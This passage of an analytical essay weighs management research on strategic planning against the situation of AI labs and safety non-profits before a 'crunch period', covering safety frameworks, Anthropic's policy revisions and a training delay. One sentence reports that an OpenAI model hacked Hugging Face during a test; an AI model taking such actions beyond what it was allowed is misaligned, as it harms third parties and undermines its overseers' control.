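Novelli and Spina think unsettled founders earned less because the training made them reconsider everything at once, while similar founders in the control group took whatever opportunities came up. Founders' forecasts are consistent with this. By the end of the study, the training had made unsettled founders less certain about their future revenue. This effect was weaker among more settled founders and reversed among the most settled. Founders' confidence and work experience did not explain the pattern.

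However, the researchers did not randomly assign firms to have a settled strategy, so another difference between the two kinds of firm could explain the result. Novelli and Spina's analysis was also exploratory. They had recorded about 20 characteristics of the firms at the start, and a researcher who checks that many will often find one that seems to matter by chance. With a *p*-value of 0.002, their result would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 attempts, but only just.

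### Planning, learning and the trials

None of these founders was doing formal strategic planning. Gambardella, Camuffo and colleagues, who ran the first trial, presented experimentation as a newer alternative to it. In *What are the effects of a scientific approach to entrepreneurial experimentation?* (2018), they contrast experimentation with predicting what will happen and allocating resources according to a plan. Founders in their next course were to fill in a business model canvas instead of writing a business plan.

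Yet the trials are relevant to the dispute between Ansoff and Mintzberg because the training combines ideas from both. Founders analyse the business before they act, as Ansoff recommended, but they treat their conclusions as guesses and expect to correct them based on how the market responds, which is closer to Mintzberg's idea of learning. The control groups, which were freer to follow their intuition, gave up less often and changed direction in a less focused way, so a formal procedure evidently can alter strategic choices. This is some evidence against Mintzberg's claim that procedures can only work out the details of strategies people already have, although nobody judged whether the trained founders' new ideas were more original.

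The London results, however, fit Mintzberg's view that formal analysis is better for elaborating a strategy than for finding one. A supporter of Ansoff could reply that nine months is too short to judge. An unsettled founder who spends six months ruling out ideas such as the gym van and the home visits will have earned little revenue, but may have avoided three years in the wrong business. The early loss would look like an investment if the unsettled firms with scientific training overtook the others within a few years, but like the paralysis by analysis that Ansoff himself described if they never caught up.

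A trial in Tanzania isolates the effect of theory more directly. According to Novelli and Spina, entrepreneurs who learned to combine a theory with evidence performed better than those who learned to rely on evidence alone. This suggests that thinking in advance about why a business should work improves on trial and error alone.

Some strategies are hard to test this way. *Strategy Experiments in Nonexperimental Settings* notes that trying a strategy can change how customers and competitors behave, so the firm may not get the same result when it acts again. The electronics seller could run another advertisement for memory cards the next week, but a hospital that opened a ward as an experiment might prompt a nearby hospital to open one too.

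### How chief executives make strategy

The founders in these trials mostly ran tiny firms, whereas Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?*, studied companies with about 2,000 employees on average. They interviewed 262 Harvard Business School graduates at manufacturing companies in the United States, Britain and Canada. About three quarters ran their companies, and the rest held other senior posts. Interviewers asked open questions about recent strategic decisions, and two people scored each answer on 14 practices. Companies scored high if, for example, they regularly looked for opportunities, compared several alternatives, based decisions on evidence and reviewed the results, and low if they mostly reacted to events and relied on intuition.

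Practices varied widely even among people from the same business school, and a company's industry explained almost none of the variation. Structure was also not a single trait, since companies that could state their strategy clearly were no more likely than others to be systematic about carrying it out. A survey that measures formality through questions about mission statements could therefore miss much of what a company does.

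A company whose decision process was one standard deviation more structured than average had nearly twice as many employees as an average company. It made 13% more strategic decisions and took 28% longer over each, but was no slower to carry them out. The manufacturers that followed a structured process therefore seem to have worked on several decisions at once. In Eisenhardt's computer firms, by contrast, teams that used more information often decided faster.

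Structured companies also grew faster. The growth figures came from tax records rather than the interviews, which avoids common-source bias. One standard deviation more structure was associated with 4.7% higher growth over one year and 9.5% over five years. But the tax records ended in 2016, before the interviews measured the companies' practices in 2017 and 2018. The average interviewee had been in the job for nearly 14 years and may have worked in much the same way throughout. Growing companies may also have adopted more structure because they had more to coordinate.

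The published version, *How do chief executive officers make strategy?* (2025), partly answers this objection. It reports higher profits as well as faster growth in structured firms, especially in industries where strategy is more complex. The advantage seems to come with the appointment of a chief executive with a structured style rather than from lasting features of the firm, which removes much of the selection effect between firms. But boards do not appoint chief executives at random, and someone who runs careful strategy meetings may also be good at other parts of the job.

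Yang and colleagues also used a change at Harvard as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that works roughly like random assignment. In 1983 Michael Porter took over the required strategy course and redesigned it around the analysis of competition, with less emphasis on how companies carry out their strategies. Students who arrived just before the change should have been much like those who arrived just after it, so a sudden difference between their later practices would probably be due to the course.

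Decades later, graduates of Porter's course made more deliberate choices about which markets to compete in. They also seemed less systematic about carrying out strategy, although this difference was significant in only some analyses. So business education can have lasting effects, both good and bad, on how people make strategy.

This natural experiment shows how the teaching changed managers' practices, but not how those practices affected their companies. Comparing the profits of companies run by people who graduated before and after 1983 would not isolate the practices' effect either, because Porter's course could have helped managers in other ways, such as by teaching them to recognize an unprofitable industry.

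### Scenario planning in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on scenario planning avoid the selection problem in studies of corporate foresight, since participants do not choose whether to use the technique. But they measure its effect on people's judgement, which is only indirectly related to a company's profits.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure, it is usually much too narrow. He had business students give ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they worked with scenarios, and found that scenarios could widen the ranges. For example, a hospital manager might first expect between 900 and 1,100 elderly patients next year, then widen this to between 750 and 1,300 after imagining a flu epidemic and a new home-care service.

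He thought scenarios worked by using one bias to counter another. A detailed story about the future seems more likely than it is, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Reading several such stories can therefore persuade people to take seriously outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. Scenarios improve accuracy only if people's original ranges were too narrow. People who already allow for enough uncertainty would become less accurate, and managers who read a single vivid scenario might become convinced by it.

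In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, managers might approve a reorganization that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "loses 400 of 600 jobs", although the two are identical. Graduate management students worked on a strategic decision with or without scenario planning. Those who used it showed less framing bias, especially if they developed full scenarios, and made better decisions by the study's measure.

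These experiments support the claim that scenarios change how people think about a decision, which the studies of company results could not establish. It is less clear how much this helps an organization. The students lacked colleagues with competing interests, a budget to defend and years of experience in the industry. A short exercise can't show whether the decision would have turned out well, or whether managers would remember the scenarios when they had to act on them.

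### Whether an average helps one organization

Snyder, Wuebker and Zenger (2026) argue in *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* that even a perfect trial showing that planning improves performance on average would be of limited use to someone making strategy. A government that subsidizes education can accept that some students will gain nothing, because it cares about the total benefit. But a company needs to know the effect on itself, because it usually makes a major strategic choice once, cannot spread the risk over many attempts, and has to fit the choice to everything else it does.

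A standard regression, performance = α + β × strategy + error, estimates a single effect, β, for all firms. Snyder and colleagues use a machine-learning method to estimate βᵢ, the effect for each firm *i*. Their example is founders naming companies after themselves. In 2010 data on 916,642 European firms, these companies had a return on assets 2.4 percentage points higher on average, but 39% of the firm-level estimates were negative. The firms' recorded characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in these estimates, so a founder could not easily predict whether the effect would be positive or negative for their own company.

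The 39% figure probably overstates how many firms would lose, because estimates for individual firms contain a lot of error. Even if the true effect were 2.4 points for every firm, errors with a standard deviation of 8.6 points would make 39% of the estimates negative.

The 4% is also hard to interpret. The method estimates each firm's effect from firms with similar recorded characteristics, so those characteristics should largely determine the estimates. A simple regression may explain only 4% of the variation in the estimates because it misses complicated combinations of characteristics, or because the estimates are mostly noise. Neither explanation shows that the effect depends on something unique to each firm. Random error in the estimates normally lowers the percentage explained, although Snyder and colleagues suggest that error makes 4% an upper limit.

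A choice can be useful to a single firm even if its effect varies widely across firms. Snyder and colleagues imagine a choice that improves performance by 0.4 in 60% of firms and reduces it by 0.1 in the rest. A firm that knows nothing else about its chances should expect to gain 0.2, so the choice is a good bet unless the loss would ruin the firm. Similarly, patients have good reason to prefer a drug that works for most people, even though any one of them may respond unusually.

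An average effect is a poor guide for an organization that knows something that changes its odds. In the London trial, an average effect near zero concealed large gains and losses, but a founder's answer to one question before the course predicted whether the training would help. Guzman's *Treatment Effects in Managerial Strategies* found that raising venture capital early had no average effect on the equity outcomes it studied, but helped some companies and harmed others. The founder, industry and location predicted which companies benefited and which were harmed, although these estimates assume that no unrecorded differences affected the results. The two studies suggest that researchers can sometimes give more specific advice than an average without building a separate theory for each firm.

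The objection is strongest for choices such as which market to enter or which company to buy. Snyder and colleagues limit it to one-time decisions that depend heavily on a firm's other decisions, and they praise the founder trials and Yang's study for examining how people make strategy. Formal planning is easier to reverse than an acquisition. An organization can plan for a year, see whether the process changed any decisions, and stop if it didn't. The average helps it decide whether planning is worth trying, and its own experience can help it decide whether to continue, although one year's results will reflect a good deal of luck.

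## Which findings apply to AI labs and AI safety organizations before a crunch period

No organization has yet been through a whole crunch period, so there is no direct evidence of how well plans for one work. AI labs and AI safety organizations have to rely on studies of oil companies, Swedish founders and business students. How well those findings apply depends partly on what the labs and safety organizations have planned so far, and much of that isn't formal strategic planning.

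### Plans for a crunch period

Eli Tyre described his 2021 post, *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, as brainstorming. He reasoned that if researchers will do most of the important safety work in the last few years, the best use of the earlier years is to make those researchers as effective as possible. He therefore suggested that they get positions close to the leading AI systems, learn the subjects they will need, practise picking up new tools quickly and find out how much rest makes them most productive. He also proposed spending a week or a month each year working with no regard for cost, to learn which expensive aids would be worth paying for in an emergency.

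One reader asked who would declare that crunch time had begun, and warned that people could waste much of the period arguing about it. Another said that AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed but never tried "fire drills", in which staff would spend a day or a week pretending that a company had just announced a breakthrough.

In *What's the short timeline plan*, published early in 2025, Marius Hobbhahn imagined a lab that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would accept a delay of at most three months. He thought that acting without a clear plan was becoming "irresponsible", and he asked labs to publish detailed plans so that outsiders could criticize them. His own list separates measures he considered absolutely necessary from lower-priority measures that would still reduce risk substantially. One reader objected that the list leaves out anything that might persuade governments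 to step in. Another doubted that omitting a single necessary measure would make catastrophe very likely. Hobbhahn agreed that it would be more accurate to say the risk would exceed what he would accept.

A plan can also contain rules for dividing money and staff as conditions change. For example, a lab might put most of its safety effort into preparing for future risks until AI makes its software research about three times faster, then shift more of that effort to the risks from its current systems. The lab wouldn't need to forecast when that will happen, but it would need to measure the speed-up, which may be difficult. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. With estimates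 that rough, a lab's staff could disagree for months about whether it had reached its threshold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask which preparations can't wait. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the last century had moved at that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They conclude that many decisions would come too fast for trial and error. Advanced AI could help with some of them, but not with problems that arrive before it does, or with agreements that people must negotiate while power is still widely shared. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise argues that people must develop plans and tools for a crisis long before it arrives. RAND's researchers are also looking for "no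 regret" investments, which would be worth making even if a particular risk never arose.

The most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is addressed mainly to governments. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described five courses open to a future American president, ranging from racing ahead (Plan D) to shutting AI development down (Plan S). Plan A is a verified agreement with China that delays superintelligence until about 2040. The group gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the plan as a minimum standard and says that anyone with a different policy should explain how it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

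These plans disagree partly because they make different assumptions. Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, while Plan A assumes that America makes only good decisions. Neither assumption is a forecast, so a lab that followed either plan literally could end up preparing for conditions that never occur.

These documents are mostly advice from individuals and small groups to other people. None is a formal strategic plan as management researchers use the term, because none records an organization analysing itself, adopting goals and reviewing them on a schedule. Labs' own safety policies come closer to being formal strategic plans.

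### What the labs have committed to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they will rely more on AI for safety work as it improves, as Ajeya Cotra noted in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wrote in his introduction that none of the companies had made a quantitative commitment about what fraction of their AI labour they would redirect during crunch time. The closest thing since then is a reallocation of staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and related work. But this is a current decision about staff, not a commitment about AI labour in a crunch period, so Wiblin's statement still seems to be true.

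The labs' main public plans are their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies for testing powerful models and restricting them if they reach dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical post on an anonymous blog, points out that each company writes its own rules, judges whether it has followed them and can change them. The post adds that a clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model first.

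Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a lab revising its plan under competitive pressure. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 in February, citing what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version drops the promise to pause and turns some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since falling behind would be bad for safety. It did not lower any of the protections it already had.

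An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic kept other parts of its plan. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, less than five months after version 3.0, and included a roadmap of goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal, on testing its safeguards against misuse, in October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. OpenAI also published a new framework in November for managing safety throughout a model's life, according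 to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report. Still, the promise Anthropic dropped was the one that could have stopped it from competing, and a lab would find such a promise hardest to keep during a crunch period.

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more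 than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the delay would make much less difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. In the group's model, postponing one training run has so little effect partly because the company's other research continues.

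Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

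All of these estimates concern when AI reaches certain abilities, but Amodei said the training delay was meant to make the company safer. Six more weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the delay postpones dangerous AI by only three days. The forecasts are a good reason to doubt that the delay gives society much extra time, but they don't measure how much it protects Anthropic's next model.

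Other slowdowns were less deliberate. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 after one of its models hacked the company Hugging Face during a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Rivals and governments can't rely on an ad hoc pause in advance, even if it turns out to be well judged, which is much of the reason for having a plan that outsiders can see.

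### Four questions about each finding

To decide whether a finding from management research applies here, we can ask whether the organizations studied resemble AI labs and AI safety organizations, whether the outcome measured resembles the one we care about, whether the benefit would arrive in time, and whether the finding probably reflects more than differences between organizations that chose to plan and those that didn't. The table applies these questions to the findings that seem most relevant.

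| Finding | Organizations | Outcome | Time span | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning had a correlation of about 0.12 with financial results | Mostly firms, so closer to labs | Profit or growth, not safety | Often the same year | Not ruled out |
| Strategic planners among large American manufacturers stayed independent more often | As large as a lab, but in older industries | Independence | About ten years | Not ruled out |
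| American founders with written plans were 16 points likelier to reach viability | As small and young as many non-profits | Revenue above expenses | Up to six years | Partly, by matching |
| Planning was linked to performance only after four years of practice | Firms of many kinds | Firm performance | Probably too long | Not ruled out |
| Founders who learned to test their ideas gave up more often | Small and young | Dropping projects, which is fairly close | 16 months at most | Yes, by random assignment |
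| Students who used scenarios showed less framing bias | Individuals | Quality of judgement, which is close | One exercise | Yes, since students did not choose |

No finding passes all four tests. Findings based on the most similar organizations and the most realistic outcomes tend to be the weakest at ruling out selection effects, while the best-designed studies are of students or the founders of tiny firms.

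There may be too little time to apply some of the results that look most encouraging. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that all of them expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If they are right, an organization that starts planning now has about a year before the crunch period is well under way. Brews and Hunt's four years of practice would last until the end of 2030. An organization that expects a longer wait has more reason to build up a planning system.

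The founder trials apply better to a short period. A research agenda is somewhat like a start-up's business idea, in that a team commits to it on thin evidence and may persist with it too long. Teaching researchers to state in advance what would prove their agenda wrong might lead them to drop weak ones sooner. But the trials did not show that the ideas founders dropped were worse than the ones they kept. In London, founders who had not settled on a business model also seemed to lose revenue after the training. A new non-profit that is still choosing its agenda could likewise lose the months before a crunch period to ruling out options.

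Scenario exercises also pass the selection test, and they are inexpensive. They might help a board notice that it is treating its favourite forecast as certain. This would be useful but modest, and there is no evidence that students' better judgement in one exercise would last through months of pressure in a real organization.

Eisenhardt's eight computer firms are probably the closest match in setting, with decisions that took months, as many would in a crunch period. Her study fails the selection test completely, but the fast teams watched current figures, compared several options at once and prepared for the worst, which suggests what a short plan might contain.

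### Large labs and small non-profits

A large lab and a five-person research group differ in most of the ways management researchers think might matter, so there is little reason to expect planning to help both equally.

| Characteristic | Large AI lab | Small, young non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Suggests a larger benefit, and planning uses a smaller share of staff time | Suggests a smaller benefit at a higher relative cost |
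| Dependence between teams | High, which favours planning | Usually low, since a few people can coordinate by talking |
| Age | Young for its size, so the expected direction is unclear | Suggests a smaller benefit, though some founders with plans did better |
| Sector | Most evidence concerns private firms, but it measures their profits | Little direct evidence on research non-profits |
| Uncertainty | No sign that it removes the benefit, but analysis may fail where nobody can interpret the facts | The same, with less money to survive a mistake |

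The best argument for planning in a lab is that it helps people coordinate. The people who train a model, protect it, test it and decide whether to release it depend on one another. If a lab decided in a crunch period to move half its computing power to safety work, the safety teams would need experiments ready to run, and other teams would need to know which of their projects to stop. Hamann and colleagues' evidence on task interdependence gives this argument some support. Mintzberg also thought that planning suits large organizations with expensive equipment and closely linked operations, but only if conditions are stable, which they aren't for AI labs.

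Small non-profits can expect less benefit from formal planning. Five researchers who share an office can find out what the others are doing without a 30-page document. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa found that planning helped new firms less than established ones. Greene and Hopp's result is more favourable, but the founders they studied needed customers, whereas most non-profits depend on grants. A written budget might keep a non-profit open without improving its research.

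The effect of sector is harder to assess. George and colleagues found no significant difference between public and private organizations, but their estimate was very uncertain, and a municipality has little in common with a group of AI researchers. A non-profit that judges itself against its own written goals would also be using the measure that makes planning look most effective.

### A break-even calculation

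Whether planning is worth the staff time it takes depends on how much output varies between organizations. Suppose that one standard deviation more planning takes 2% of staff time and causes output to rise by 0.12 standard deviations, before accounting for that lost time. If output is proportional to the time spent producing it, the lost time lowers output by 2% of the mean. Planning then raises net output if 0.12 standard deviations is more than 2% of the mean, which requires a standard deviation greater than about 17% of the mean (0.02/0.12).

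For example, suppose that similar research groups complete an average of ten useful projects a year. Each group gives up 0.2 projects to do the planning, which then raises output by 0.12 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is four projects, planning adds 0.48 projects, for a net gain of 0.28. If the groups are more alike and the standard deviation is one project, planning adds 0.12, for a net loss of 0.08.

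| Cost in staff time | True effect, in standard deviations | Standard deviation needed, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.12 | 2% |
| 2% | 0.12 | 17% |
| 2% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.03 | 67% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 42% |

Research groups probably differ by much more than 17%. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best people in some research fields can achieve several hundred times as much as their colleagues. Among such groups, even a small true effect could be worth 2% of everyone's time.

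The weak point is the assumption that planning causes better results. The 0.12 is a correlation between planning and financial results, and good management alone could produce it. Suppose the standard deviation is half the mean, and the true effect is either 0.12 or zero. Planning then adds 6% if it works and takes away 2% either way, so it is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in three chance of working. Given the evidence so far, a reader could reasonably put the chance above or below that.

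The share of staff time that planning takes also depends on the organization's size. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, 180 hours of planning takes 2% of a five-person group's time. A 500-person lab could spend ten times as many hours and use only 0.2% of its staff time. A small group can save time by writing a shorter plan, and nobody has found that the benefits of planning come from the document's length.

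Averages of this kind may also not reflect how a crunch plan would help. A firm's time is worth roughly the same from one year to the next, but an hour in a crunch period could be worth several hours now. If it is worth five, 100 hours of planning today break even by saving 20 hours later. If there is only a 50% chance that the crunch period resembles the one in the plan, the plan has to save 40 hours when it does. None of the management studies tested a benefit like this.

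### Whether to plan more or learn by doing

Some people have argued for years that the field plans too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's alignment plan but strongly supported its decision to publish one. According to their colleague Rob Bensinger, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with branches if necessary. The contributor who introduced Plan A on Astral Codex Ten wrote that "nobody has a plan" for AI turning out to be as important as its makers expect. He also cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future.

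The best reason to plan early is that some preparations take longer than the crunch period. Hobbhahn observed that some security measures take years to develop but don't feel urgent now, so they will exist only if a developer plans far ahead. A lab can't rely on learning by doing when a measure would take years to develop after the lab discovers it needs it.

However, AI plans have gone out of date quickly. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By November, he and his colleagues expected it in 2027. A month-by-month plan made in July would have lost about a year by then. Kokotajlo's group also changed its mind about Plan A soon after publishing it. Plan A puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with domestic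 regulation. Both cases fit Mintzberg's fallacy of predetermination well.

*Enough about AI timelines* argues that anyone who changes strategy whenever a new model appears should instead choose an action that works under many timelines, and it recommends campaigning for a pause. A reply partly agrees but blames the narrower mistake of planning around a single median year. Planning for a range of dates would also lead to actions that work under many timelines, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. This reasoning is close to the argument for scenario planning.

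Kokotajlo doesn't expect anyone to follow Plan A exactly. He thinks people will probably "muddle through", but will do it better if they have already thought about the possibilities. He quoted the saying "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and compared AI to war, where no offensive goes exactly as planned but an army that doesn't plan will lose.

The saying is plausible, but it makes planning hard to evaluate, because planners can credit the plan if it works and the thinking behind it if it fails. A fair test would compare people who had planned for the wrong future with people who hadn't planned at all, and see who responded better to what happened. If the saying is right, an organization could discard the document and keep most of the benefit, which would make the evidence on formal written plans less relevant than the experiments on scenarios.

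Much of the disagreement depends on whether organizations will notice their mistakes in time to correct them. Honda could sell the wrong motorcycles for a year and recover. Kokotajlo fears that some failures in advanced AI would stay hidden until it was too late to fix them. If he is right, trial and error would be a poor guide, but this is only a limited argument for planning, because planners who can't observe failures can't tell whether their preparations would prevent them either.

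Forbes's distinction between clear and ambiguous information suggests where to focus planning. An organization can decide now who has the authority to declare a crunch period, which projects it would stop and whom it would call, and it can estimate how long its money would last. The facts behind these decisions are fairly clear. Planning for which danger will appear first or what a government will do is much harder, and a detailed plan for either would probably repeat the mistake of the executives Eisenhardt studied who spent six months forecasting technical trends.

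Fire drills would combine the two approaches. In a one-day drill, a small group might discover that two people each thought the other would speak to journalists, or that nobody could authorize emergency spending. The group would learn by doing before mistakes had serious consequences. A drill can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, and it might train people for the wrong one, but it takes a five-person group only about 40 hours of staff time, well under 1% of its working year.

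### Benefits to the organization and benefits to the world

Management researchers study whether planning helps the organization that does it, while people who work on AI safety mostly want to know whether planning makes the world safer. The answers can differ, especially for a lab.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure performance. Managers often rate their firm against its competitors, so a firm can score higher by taking customers from a rival. If two labs both plan better and each keeps customers it would have lost to the other, neither gains anything, and both may release more powerful models sooner. So even if planning does improve lab performance, the public may not benefit and could be harmed.

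A plan can also serve the company's interests by omitting measures that would mainly benefit others. Suppose a two-month pause would cost a lab $1 billion and lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $10 billion, but the lab pays the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. A lab that plans for its own performance would reject the pause, and would do so more reliably if its planning were more rigorous.

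In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI development as a whole. If they are right, better planning inside one lab can't remove that pressure, although a lab could plan what it would do if its rivals agreed to slow down too.

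Anthropic replies that its own success can help everyone. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces push others to adopt them. For example, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

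Both effects could be real, and we can't tell from lab performance which is larger. What a lab does with its lead would be more useful evidence. The November delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, since the company gave up six weeks that it considered valuable. Dropping the promise to pause counts against it, unless falling behind would have made the world less safe, as Anthropic argued. That argument is convenient for any company that wants to keep going. It would be more credible if the company said in advance how far ahead it would have to be before it slowed down, and how much it would then slow down.

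Safety non-profits have goals closer to the public interest, but they too can gain at one another's expense. Karlsson and Honig found that new organizations wrote plans largely because outsiders expected them to, and rarely looked at the plans again. If a non-profit writes an impressive plan and wins a grant that another group would have used equally well, planning has helped the non-profit without improving AI safety. Planning would still look successful in a survey that measured income or survival.

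Some planning mostly benefits people outside the organization that does it. If one group works out how to run a good drill and publishes the instructions, 50 others can use them. If several groups agree beforehand on who will advise governments and who will check labs' claims, they avoid duplicating work in the months when they have the least time to spare. No single organization has much reason to pay for such planning, so a funder might have to. Management research offers little help here, since George and colleagues found no studies of joint planning of this kind.
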